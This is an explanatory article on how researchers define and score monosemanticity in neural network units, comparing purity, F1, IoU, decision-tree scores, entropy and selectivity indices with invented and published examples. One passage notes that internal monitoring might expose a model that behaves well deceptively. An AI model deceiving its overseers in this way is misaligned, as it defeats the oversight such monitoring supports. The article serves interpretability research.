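# Operational definitions and scoring of monosemanticity in neural network units

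## What a monosemanticity score is meant to measure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the many layers of simple arithmetic that turn its input into its output, rather than the input and output alone. To do this they need to break the network into parts, and the explanation works best when each part represents one thing, such as Arabic text or recipes. Such a part is called monosemantic ("single-meaning"), while a part that represents several unrelated things is called polysemantic. A monosemanticity score is meant to measure how close a part comes to having one meaning. Researchers compute these scores in quite different ways and have not agreed on what counts as having one meaning.

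### Neurons, latents and experts

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron is one position in such a list. To compute a neuron's activation, the model multiplies numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron fires on an input when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, and its firing set is the set of inputs on which it fires.

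Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers who inspected text-processing networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In the older image network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

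The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. This works because most features are rare. Few texts contain both Korean and an HTTP request, so those two features can share neurons and seldom interfere with each other. As a result, each neuron contributes to many directions and looks polysemantic when examined alone.

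Crowding is probably not the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token, and a model with a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly after A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition. The team had tried to train language models without superposition by forcing their activity to be sparse, and gave up on the approach partly for this reason.

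They turned to a tool that works on a finished model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) says how strongly that direction is present. Each entry i of the dictionary is a latent, and fᵢ(x) is the latent's activation. (Many papers call latents "features".) The SAE computes fᵢ(x) much as a neuron computes its own activation, from a weighted sum with negative values set to zero. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the latents' activations, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using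 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The SAE learns only from the activations. It gets no information about what the rest of the model does with them.

Researchers can also score larger parts of some models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them to run on each token. Designers adopted this arrangement to save computation, but it raises the question of whether each expert specializes in a subject. "Unit" here means anything a researcher might score, whether a neuron, a latent or an expert. For an expert, the scorer must also decide whether to count the router's choice or the expert's output as the activation.

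### Why researchers want units with one meaning

The forum post *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of two neurons that each encode five features and are joined by one weight. That weight governs 25 connections between features, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matters on a given input. If each unit had one meaning, the weight would describe one connection, and a researcher could follow a computation from unit to unit.

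The same problem affects attribution, which traces an output back to the parts that contributed most to it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate it with the token "Socrates" in the syllogism about mortality. The token is a name, the subject of a premise and a stand-in for a logical variable, among other things, so knowing that a model's answer depended on it explains very little about how the model reached that answer. Attribution to neurons has the same problem, because superposition mixes features there too. Latents are at least another set of units to which outputs can be attributed.

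Bricken and colleagues list what a sound decomposition would allow, including monitoring a model for the activation of a particular feature, changing its behaviour predictably by changing a few values, and showing that it used a given property of the input on a given example. The first two explain the interest in safety. Barez and colleagues point out that training on human feedback and adversarial testing both work on a model's behaviour, and that neither is robust to a model that behaves well deceptively. Monitoring an internal unit might reveal what the model's outputs don't show, but only if the unit's activation means what the monitor's builders think it means.

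A high monosemanticity score is meant to justify calling latent 3450 "the Arabic-script latent" and reasoning as though that name were accurate.

### Five criteria

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds that current research uses at least five criteria for calling a unit monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues' latents provide examples for all five. Kola Ayonrinde and Raphaël Millière presented the short paper in July 2026 at ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* workshop.

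One criterion is a coherent firing set, meaning that the inputs that make the unit fire belong together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fires. The latent is only weakly active on most of the remaining 19%.

A unit detects a concept reliably if it fires when the concept is present. The same latent does less well on this test. In a random sample it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues tested both properties but cared more about whether the concept is present when the unit fires, because the typical polysemantic neuron fires on plainly unrelated things. A coherent firing set rules that out, even if the unit misses half the instances of its concept.

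The third thing researchers look for is a short description of when the unit fires. One latent in the study fired on some strings of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and for a while nobody could state the rule. Then the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. They could now describe the latent, even though it had not changed.

A unit has a single causal role when it has one function in the model's computation. Researchers test for this by changing the unit's activation and observing the effect on the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and at little else. They also held latents at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretation of those latents.

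Finally, calling a unit monosemantic may mean that it cannot be usefully split further. In the smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, a single latent fired on all base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three in its place, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that decode to text, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Whether the original latent had one meaning or three depends on whether the distinction is useful. Here it was somewhat useful, because a single-digit token in base64 is almost never followed by another digit (the tokenizer would have merged the two), and the digit latent accordingly lowers the probability the model assigns to a digit coming next.

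### Which criteria define the property

Ayonrinde and Millière argue that these criteria serve three different purposes, and that much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from confusing them. Some criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand, which is a different quality. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it must not improve the explanation at the level of detail the researcher has chosen. On the most natural reading, a coherent firing set and reliable detection are then evidence of monosemanticity, and a short description makes the unit easier to understand.

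There are good reasons to accept the demotion of the firing set. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could reflect patterns in the data that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their trained model at random and fitting an SAE to the result. Many of the latents they got fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". A firing set can hardly be more coherent than that, and yet the shuffling had destroyed whatever the model had learned to do with those tokens. (The other latents from the shuffled model mostly made no sense, which is why the authors still concluded that training creates real structure.)

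Requiring a monosemantic unit to have a short description could exclude some units that have a single function. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith imagines a unit that works like a loop counter in a program, tracking how many times some internal procedure has run. The unit would have one clear function but match nothing in the input or the output, so a person reading the texts that activate it would see no pattern and probably call it polysemantic. Smith does not claim that anyone has found such a unit in this form, only that there is no reason to rule it out.

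Current metrics mostly measure the demoted criteria. For example, *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a method for splitting polysemantic neurons, scores monosemanticity by whether the inputs that strongly activate a unit are similar, whether the unit responds strongly to examples of the concept, and whether a one-concept description predicts its activations. If Ayonrinde and Millière are right, a unit could score well on all three without being monosemantic.

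Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed in advance at a stated level of detail. They note that researchers can check the property directly in an artificial setting, where the true concepts are known. Nobody has the full set of concepts for a real language model, so researchers can only test whether an explanation of a unit predicts its behaviour on new inputs. Zhang and Wang call this "checkable" evidence and say it depends on the level of detail, the test data, and the language models that write and grade the explanation. Such evidence can be useful even when it is inconclusive, particularly to someone with 100,000 latents to sort.

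Researchers can also test how well activations indicate causal role. Bricken and colleagues had a language model write explanations of latents from their activations alone, then use each explanation to pick out the tokens that the latent makes more likely to come next. Accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations therefore carry information about causal role, but far from all of it. The latents came from a one-layer model, in which they act on the output almost directly. In a deep model, the connection between activations and causal role might well be weaker.

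A scorer could also dispute the definition itself. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines monosemanticity as having a consistent semantic meaning, so that a unit's activation reliably goes with a specific pattern, and treats this consistency as necessary for any clear interpretation. By this definition the loop counter is not monosemantic, because it has a single purpose but no readable meaning. Smith instead holds that the meaning of a unit is its use in the network. He reports latents in a small model that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical circuit, although their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something narrower. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it has practical consequences because someone who wants to monitor or edit a model needs to know how its units are used.

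The two defining criteria are also hard to apply. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. He also describes a model that represents colour and shape separately, with three values of each. A dictionary with spare capacity might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, instead of six for the individual colours and shapes. Each of the nine would look specific, but together they would describe the model less well than the six. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues more generally that SAE latents are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so a finding that no further split helps applies only to the splits someone has tried. Causal claims need the same care, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence among the field's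 recurring faults.

On balance, scoring units by their firing sets is easier to defend than calling the result monosemanticity. Firing sets are easy to collect and give some evidence of a unit's causal role, but a score built on them measures a symptom of monosemanticity, and different symptoms may disagree even for the same unit. They also may not change in step with causal measures. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* describes image models trained so that related units sit close together. In one setting, clusters of neighbouring units were 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random sets of the same size, while the usual monosemanticity scores of individual neurons did not change. This is not a direct contradiction, because the causal result concerns clusters and the scores concern single neurons, but it does mean that a model's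 causal organisation can change a great deal without a change in the scores.

### Three invented units

An invented example shows where the criteria differ. A dataset contains 1,000 texts, 250 each on sport, politics, science and cooking. Each topic splits into two subtopics of 125 texts. Sport splits into football and tennis, and cooking into baking and grilling. The subtopics of politics and science are unnamed because no unit's activation differs between the two subtopics of either topic. The table below gives the activations of three units, A, B and C, with a dash for zero.

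| Texts | Number | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (sport) | 125 | strength 1 on 25 texts | strength 3 on 60 texts | strength 1 on all |
| Tennis (sport) | 125 | strength 1 on 25 texts | – | strength 1 on all |
| Politics | 250 | – | – | strength 2 on all |
| Science | 250 | – | – | strength 3 on all |
| Baking (cooking) | 125 | – | strength 1 on 40 texts | strength 4 on all |
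| Grilling (cooking) | 125 | – | – | strength 4 on all |

Which of the three is monosemantic?

Unit A seems monosemantic because it fires only on sport. But it doesn't fire on most sport texts, and someone who treats football and tennis as separate concepts will say it has two meanings. Unit B fires on football and baking, which are largely unrelated, and this is the usual mark of a polysemantic unit. However, its strong activations all come from football, so a researcher who looked only at those would never learn about the baking. Unit C fires on everything, so its firing set has no theme, but the strength of its activation always identifies the text's topic. One could describe it as representing a single concept, "topic", or as four concepts sharing one unit.

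The table shows only activations, not how later layers use them. If later layers used Unit C only to choose vocabulary suited to the topic, there would be a good case that Unit C has a single causal role. If they used Unit A for football in one place and tennis in another, the case for Unit A would be weaker than the coherent set of inputs it fires on suggests.

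## Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

The simplest way to score a unit requires a dataset in which every input is already labelled. The scorer runs the inputs through the model, finds those on which the unit fires, counts how often each label occurs among them, and pairs the unit with the label that matches best. The result depends on the concept list, the firing threshold, and how the match is scored. A unit can fire on inputs that lack the concept or stay silent on inputs that have it, and the common scores weigh these two errors differently.

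### Purity, coverage, F1 and intersection-over-union

Write F for the unit's firing set and K for the set of inputs that carry the label. Then:

- purity = |F ∩ K| / |F|, the share of the firing set that has the label
- coverage = |F ∩ K| / |K|, the share of the labelled inputs on which the unit fires
- F1 = 2|F ∩ K| / (|F| + |K|), the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, which lies nearer the smaller of the two
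- intersection-over-union (IoU) = |F ∩ K| / |F ∪ K|, the overlap as a share of all inputs in either set

Many papers call purity and coverage "precision" and "recall", but they differ on which is which. If a paper treats the unit as a detector of the concept, purity is precision and coverage is recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, instead treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "recall" is purity.

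The table below gives scores for the three invented units, using the four topics as the concept list and counting any activation above zero as firing. Sport is the best label for Units A and B on all four scores. For Unit C, the four topics tie.

| Unit | Texts in firing set | Texts with best label | Purity | Coverage | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
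| B | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.343 | 0.207 |
| C | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.250 |

Unit A ranks first on purity and Unit C ranks last. F1 and IoU reverse this order because both fall when a unit misses instances of its concept, and Unit A misses 200 of the 250 sport texts while Unit C misses none. Unit B scores slightly higher than Unit A on both, despite its 40 baking texts, because it detects ten more sport texts.

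A unit that fires on every input would have the same F1 as Unit C, 0.400. If a concept occurs in a share p of the data, a unit that always fires has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), and p is a quarter here. With six equally common topics, that unit's F1 would be 0.286, below Unit A's 0.333. The reversal therefore depends partly on how common the topics are, and an F1 or IoU is hard to interpret without the score for constant firing.

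F1 and IoU always rank two matches the same way, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). But their averages over units may not rank two layers the same way. For example, if one layer has two units with IoUs of 0 and 1, and another has two units with IoUs of 0.5, both layers have an average IoU of 0.5, but the average F1 is 0.5 in the first and 0.667 in the second.

### When each score is the right one

Suppose someone uses Unit A to detect text about sport. Every text it fires on is about sport, but so are 200 of the 950 texts it doesn't fire on. That is 21%, only slightly below the 25% one would guess without the unit. Purity is the right score for judging how far to trust the unit when it fires, and coverage is the right score for judging how many instances it will miss.

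F1 and IoU suit the different task of choosing a name for a unit from several candidates. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the three pets.

| Candidate label | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

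Purity is perfect for "pet", but also for "animal", which is too broad. Coverage is perfect for "pet" and for the two labels that are too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet", the right label, than for every other label.

The same weaknesses appear in real networks. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons from image and language models, paired each with its correct or best-matching concept, and then corrupted the concept's labels in two tests. In the first, they deleted half the labels at random. In the second, they added random labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should drop in both tests. Purity dropped for 98.7% of neurons in the first test but for none in the second. Coverage dropped for 45.7% in the first and 99.8% in the second. F1 and IoU dropped for more than 93% of neurons in both tests. The researchers advise against relying on purity or coverage alone.

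Another test used neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's output layer. It measured how consistently each score ranked correct neuron–label pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0 and perfect ordering gets 1. F1 and IoU both averaged 0.81, only slightly above coverage at 0.80, while purity averaged 0.67.

However, both experiments are about choosing a label for a unit, and a score that works well for that may not be a good measure of monosemanticity. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron as one that fires on concept X or concept Y, so a label naming only X is too narrow. Purity falls in this case, but coverage can stay at 1.0 however many other things the neuron responds to. A low F1 might reflect either extra meanings or missed instances. Unit A and Unit B have nearly the same F1, but only one of them responds to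 a second topic.

Purity needs a concept list without catch-all labels, since every unit has a purity of 1.0 for "text". Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, meet this condition by assuming that concepts don't overlap and that each input represents exactly one. They call a neuron monosemantic if only inputs that share one concept activate it, which means it has a purity of 1.0. By this definition, Unit A is monosemantic even though it misses four-fifths of the sport texts. The definition therefore seems suitable for judging whether the unit has one meaning, but not whether it can be trusted as a sport detector.

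All four scores reduce activation to firing or not firing. The Pearson correlation between a unit's activation and the label also uses the strength of the activation, and it performed best in the test on known neurons, at 0.88. It gives different results on the invented units too. Units A and B correlate with sport almost equally, at 0.397 and 0.396, because Unit B's strong activations all fall on football and make up for the weak ones on baking. Unit C correlates with cooking at 0.775, simply because its activation is highest on cooking texts.

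### Network Dissection and single-neuron probes

With *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made label matching a standard tool for image networks. They assembled a dataset with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set the threshold so that it was active at 0.5% of image positions, then computed the IoU between its active regions and each concept's regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

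*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* calls that cut-off "surprisingly low", and it is equivalent to an F1 of only 0.077. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors, but the ranking of networks stays stable. A low cut-off is hard to avoid with this activation threshold. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels can't have an IoU above 0.05 with a concept that fills 10% of them, even if every active pixel is correct.

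A more serious limitation for testing monosemanticity is that when a unit passed the cut-off for several concepts, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring one. A unit that detected both cats and car fronts would therefore look the same in the results as one that detected only cats. Network Dissection did show that some units match human concepts far better than random directions do. When the researchers randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation removed no information from the layer. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also argues that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

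Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied a similar approach to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a labelled property of the text from a model's activations, and in the simplest case each probe used only one neuron. They ranked neurons mainly by F1 and used purity and coverage to diagnose imperfect matches. One neuron had high coverage but low purity for passive verbs because it also fired on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another had high purity but low coverage for verbs in general, and did not fire on passive verbs, among others. High purity with low coverage may therefore mean that the unit represents something narrower than the label. Low purity with high coverage is more ambiguous, since the unit might represent a broader concept or several unrelated ones.

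Their study also shows how a dataset's make-up can inflate purity. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. Most of the rest were section titles, which the probing data barely included. Suppose a unit fires on every title token and on 1% of other tokens. Its purity is 0.99 if titles make up half the tokens in the dataset, but 0.50 if they make up 1%, as they might in ordinary text. Its coverage is 1.0 in both cases. A purity score is only meaningful if it is measured on data with roughly the mix of inputs the unit will be used on.

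### Whether a concept lives in one unit

So far the scorer has started from a unit and looked for its concept. It can also start from a concept and look for its units, and the results can differ. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text. Each could have a purity of 1.0 for base64, but nobody could use just one of them to detect all base64 text or switch it off.

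In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, presented at NeurIPS, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compute a Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) by training a decision tree to distinguish texts that have a given concept from texts that lack it. The tree classifies each text through a sequence of threshold tests on single latents. The first test uses the latent that best separates the two groups, and that latent's accuracy is a₀.

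The researchers then delete that latent and train a new tree on the others. If the concept lived in the deleted latent alone, accuracy should now fall to the 0.5 that guessing achieves. With a_p for the accuracy of the best single latent after p deletions, the local score is

local@p = 2 × (a₀ − a_p)

It equals 1 if the best latent was perfect and the remaining ones are useless. For the third measurement they return to the original tree and let it use more latents. Writing cᵢ for its accuracy at the i-th step, and n for the step at which it becomes almost perfect, the global score is

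global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − a₀)

This equals 1 if additional latents bring no improvement. The final score combines the three measurements and averages them over all the concepts tested:

FMS@p = average of a₀ × (local@p + global) / 2

For example, an existing SAE for the language model Llama 3 had a best-latent accuracy of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. Its FMS@1 was 0.34. Removing the best latent barely lowered accuracy, and using more latents raised it steeply, so the concept was spread over many latents.

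Härle and colleagues also trained two SAEs on Llama 3, each with 24,576 latents. One was an ordinary SAE, and the other was a "guided" SAE with an additional training objective that pushed one reserved latent per concept to follow that concept's labels.

| Concept | SAE | a₀ | Local@1 | Global | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
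| Shakespearean style | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Private information (24 types) | ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Private information (24 types) | guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Average | ordinary | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Average | guided | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The average FMS@1 rose from 0.27 to 0.52. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's single best latent. The improvement was smallest for toxicity, perhaps because toxicity covers several concepts, such as profanity and hate speech, that have their own latents.

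An FMS of 0.27 is worse than it looks, because a concept that no latent represents at all would still score 0.25. The best latent for such a concept is at chance, so a₀ is 0.5 and the local score is 0. Adding more latents doesn't help, so the global score is 1, the maximum, and the FMS is 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. The ordinary SAE scored only slightly higher, even though its best latents carried some information about the concepts.

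A local score of 0.29 means that deleting the guided latent lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That leaves the next-best latent at roughly 0.72, close to the 0.70 reached by the best latent in the ordinary SAE. Guided training thus created a much better latent for each concept, but the concept could still be read from the other latents about as well as before.

A high FMS doesn't imply that the best unit has only one meaning, as Unit C shows. This example assumes that the three invented units are the whole dictionary and that the sport texts have the same total weight as the other texts. Sport is the only topic on which Unit C's activation is as low as 1, so a single threshold on Unit C identifies sport perfectly and a₀ is 1.0. Without Unit C, the best remaining test is whether Unit B's activation exceeds 1, with an accuracy of 0.62. The local score is 0.76, the global score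 is 1, and the FMS for sport is 0.88. The same calculation for cooking gives 0.96, again because of Unit C. Unit C has the lowest purity of the three but produces a high FMS for two topics, because the formula scores each concept separately and has no penalty for a latent that identifies several.

### CBM-Bench's purity

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses "purity" for a score that also starts from the concept. The benchmark evaluates concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first predict a set of human-named concepts and then base their answer on those predictions alone. The units here are the concept predictors.

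The researchers compare every true concept C with every predictor P by a distance called the variation of information:

VI(C, P) = H(C | P) + H(P | C)

H(C | P) is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the predictor's value is known, and H(P | C) is the reverse. The distance, VI, is zero when each determines the other. CBM-Bench converts VI into an agreement score, 1/(1 + VI), which is 1 for a perfect match. Its purity score is the average, over all concepts, of the gap between the highest and second-highest agreement scores for each concept.

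CBM-Bench's purity measures whether a concept is represented by a single unit. If a model contains two identical predictors that match a concept exactly, each has a purity of 1.0 in the label-counting sense, because it fires on that concept and nothing else. However, the gap between their agreement scores is zero, so the concept contributes nothing to CBM-Bench's purity. The local part of the FMS would also fall to zero. Unlike the FMS, CBM-Bench's formula takes some account of a unit's other meanings, because H(P | C) grows when a predictor also responds to other things. But this only lowers the agreement scores, and the result still depends on how far the best predictor is ahead of the runner-up.

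The gap also depends on the dataset. Suppose a concept has a perfect predictor, and the runner-up is an unrelated predictor that fires as often as the concept occurs. With uncertainty measured in bits, the gap is 0.67 if the concept occurs in half the images but only 0.14 if it occurs in 1% of them. The gap is smaller for the rare concept because in most images the concept is absent and the unrelated predictor doesn't fire, so the two agree. Concepts that occur together also shrink the gap. Pascal-Part, one of the benchmark's three datasets, has 842 training images with a left ear and 844 with a right ear, presumably mostly the same images. A perfect predictor for one ear would predict the other almost as well, so both gaps would be small.

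On all three datasets, Alshami and colleagues found higher purity in "hard" models, which pass each concept on as a yes or no, than in "soft" models, which pass on a graded value. But the purer models were often worse classifiers. On PartImageNet, where models must distinguish 158 classes using 40 concepts, the hard models classified 9–10% of images correctly and the soft ones 71–75%. Even a classifier given the true concepts as yes-or-no values reached only about 12%, so the soft models' graded values must have carried information beyond the concepts they were named after.

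## Scoring the spread of a unit's activations across concepts

Purity depends only on the most common label in a unit's firing set. If 60% of the texts that activate a unit are about sport, its purity is 0.6 whether the other 40% are all about cooking or come from thirty different topics. Several other scores use the full spread of labels, and some also use how strongly the unit fires on each concept. Like purity, these scores need a labelled dataset.

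### Label entropy

Label entropy measures how evenly a firing set is divided among labels. If p_c is the share of the firing set that carries label c, then

entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

The entropy is 0 if every input has the same label, and its maximum, log₂ k, occurs when all k labels are equally common. Unit A fires only on sport texts, so its entropy is 0 bits. Unit B fires on 60 sport texts and 40 cooking texts, which gives 0.97 bits. Unit C's entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four topics. If Unit B's 40 non-sport texts were split evenly among the other three topics, its purity would still be 0.6, but its entropy would rise to 1.60 bits.

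Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, computed label entropy for the latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They changed the basic method by weighting each image by the latent's activation on it and including only the images that activated the latent most strongly.

Weighting has a moderate effect on the invented units. It lowers Unit B's entropy to 0.68 bits, because its football activations are three times as strong as its baking activations, and Unit C's to 1.85 bits. Keeping only the strongest activations has a much larger effect. Unit B's 60 strongest activations are all on football, and Unit C's 250 strongest are all on cooking, so keeping only the top 50 texts for each unit would give all three an entropy of 0.

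The same two choices appear in other label-based scores. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines an early class selectivity index using the activation-weighted labels of each neuron's top images. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which studies how to train more interpretable SAEs, reports purity with and without weighting. Unit B's purity would be 0.82 with weighting and 0.6 without.

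A unit with high entropy can still have a single meaning. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could interpret, those with low entropy represented something distinctive, such as a specific class of object, while those with higher entropy represented a style shared by their images. A style latent may well have one meaning, but its images come from many classes because the labels name objects, not styles. Many of the latents that fired rarely and weakly also had high entropy, and these were uninterpretable. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish style latents from uninterpretable ones, so someone has to look at the images.

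### Comparing average activations

Another approach compares a unit's average activation on its best class with its average on the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience to define the class selectivity index:

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class with the highest mean, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. For units whose activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, if the mean is the same for every class, to 1, if the unit is active for only one class.

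Unit A averages 0.2 on sport and 0 elsewhere, so its index is 1.0. Unit B averages 0.72 on sport and 0.053 on the other topics combined, for an index of 0.86. Unit C averages 4 on cooking and 2 elsewhere, for an index of 0.33. The units rank in the same order as they do by purity, but Unit B scores much higher than its purity of 0.6. Its baking activations are weak, and averaging them with two topics on which it never fires reduces their effect further.

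This dilution gets worse as the number of classes grows. A unit that responds equally to m out of k equally common classes, and to nothing else, has an index of (k − m)/(k + m − 2). With four classes, a unit that responds to two of them scores 0.5. With 1,000 classes, it scores 0.998, and even a unit that responds equally to 50 classes scores 0.91. If the concept list is long, an index above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a unit has one meaning.

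In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had an index above 0.9. Only 14 had a purity above 0.9, even though the researchers calculated purity from just the 60 images that activated each unit most.

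They also describe a unit in another layer that scored well on both measures, with an index of 0.92 and a purity of 0.98. Of its top 60 images, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, but the unit did not respond at all to 72 of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch images. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. This is partly because only about one image in 580 was a Monarch, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections. Gale and colleagues conclude that the index and purity both give misleadingly high estimates. The index does so partly because a class mean contains no information about how activations vary within the class.

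The index can also be misleadingly low. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) repeats the warning. Unit C is an extreme case, since it identifies the topic of every text perfectly but scores only 0.33.

### The response ratio

The dilution disappears if the scorer adds up the responses to other concepts instead of averaging them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did this for small networks trained on artificial data. They had created the features themselves, so they could present one feature at a time at unit strength and record each neuron's response:

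response ratio = strongest response / sum of all positive responses

A neuron that responds equally to m features has a ratio of 1/m, however many features there are in total. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if its ratio exceeded 0.999, which means its other responses must add up to less than about a thousandth of the strongest one. They describe the exact cut-off as arbitrary.

The cut-off seems to have mattered little in these networks, because many neurons had a ratio of almost exactly 1. In one model with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two each, and the other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. Models trained with lower learning rates reached the same loss with far fewer monosemantic neurons.

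Researchers cannot present a real language model with one feature at a time, but they can use a unit's mean activation on each topic in place of its response to each feature. Units A, B and C then have ratios of 1.0, 0.82 and 0.40, and only Unit A passes.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient variant in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. They trained small networks on data drawn from 25 clusters and selected the neurons whose weights pointed towards a single cluster. They called a selected neuron monosemantic if more than half of its mean squared activation came from that cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would get 4% from each. The share of selected neurons that passed was 66% in networks using ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and 96% in networks using ReGLU, which multiplies the output of a ReLU by a second weighted sum. However,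 the selected neurons were only 16% of the active neurons in the ReLU networks and 44% in the ReGLU networks, so roughly 10% and 42% of all active neurons passed both tests.

Squaring gives strong activations more weight. Unit B's share for sport is 0.93, and Unit C's share for cooking is 16/30, or 0.53. All three invented units would pass this cut-off if the scorer assigned each to its best topic, even though one of them fires on every text in the dataset.

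### Separability from the Jensen–Shannon distance

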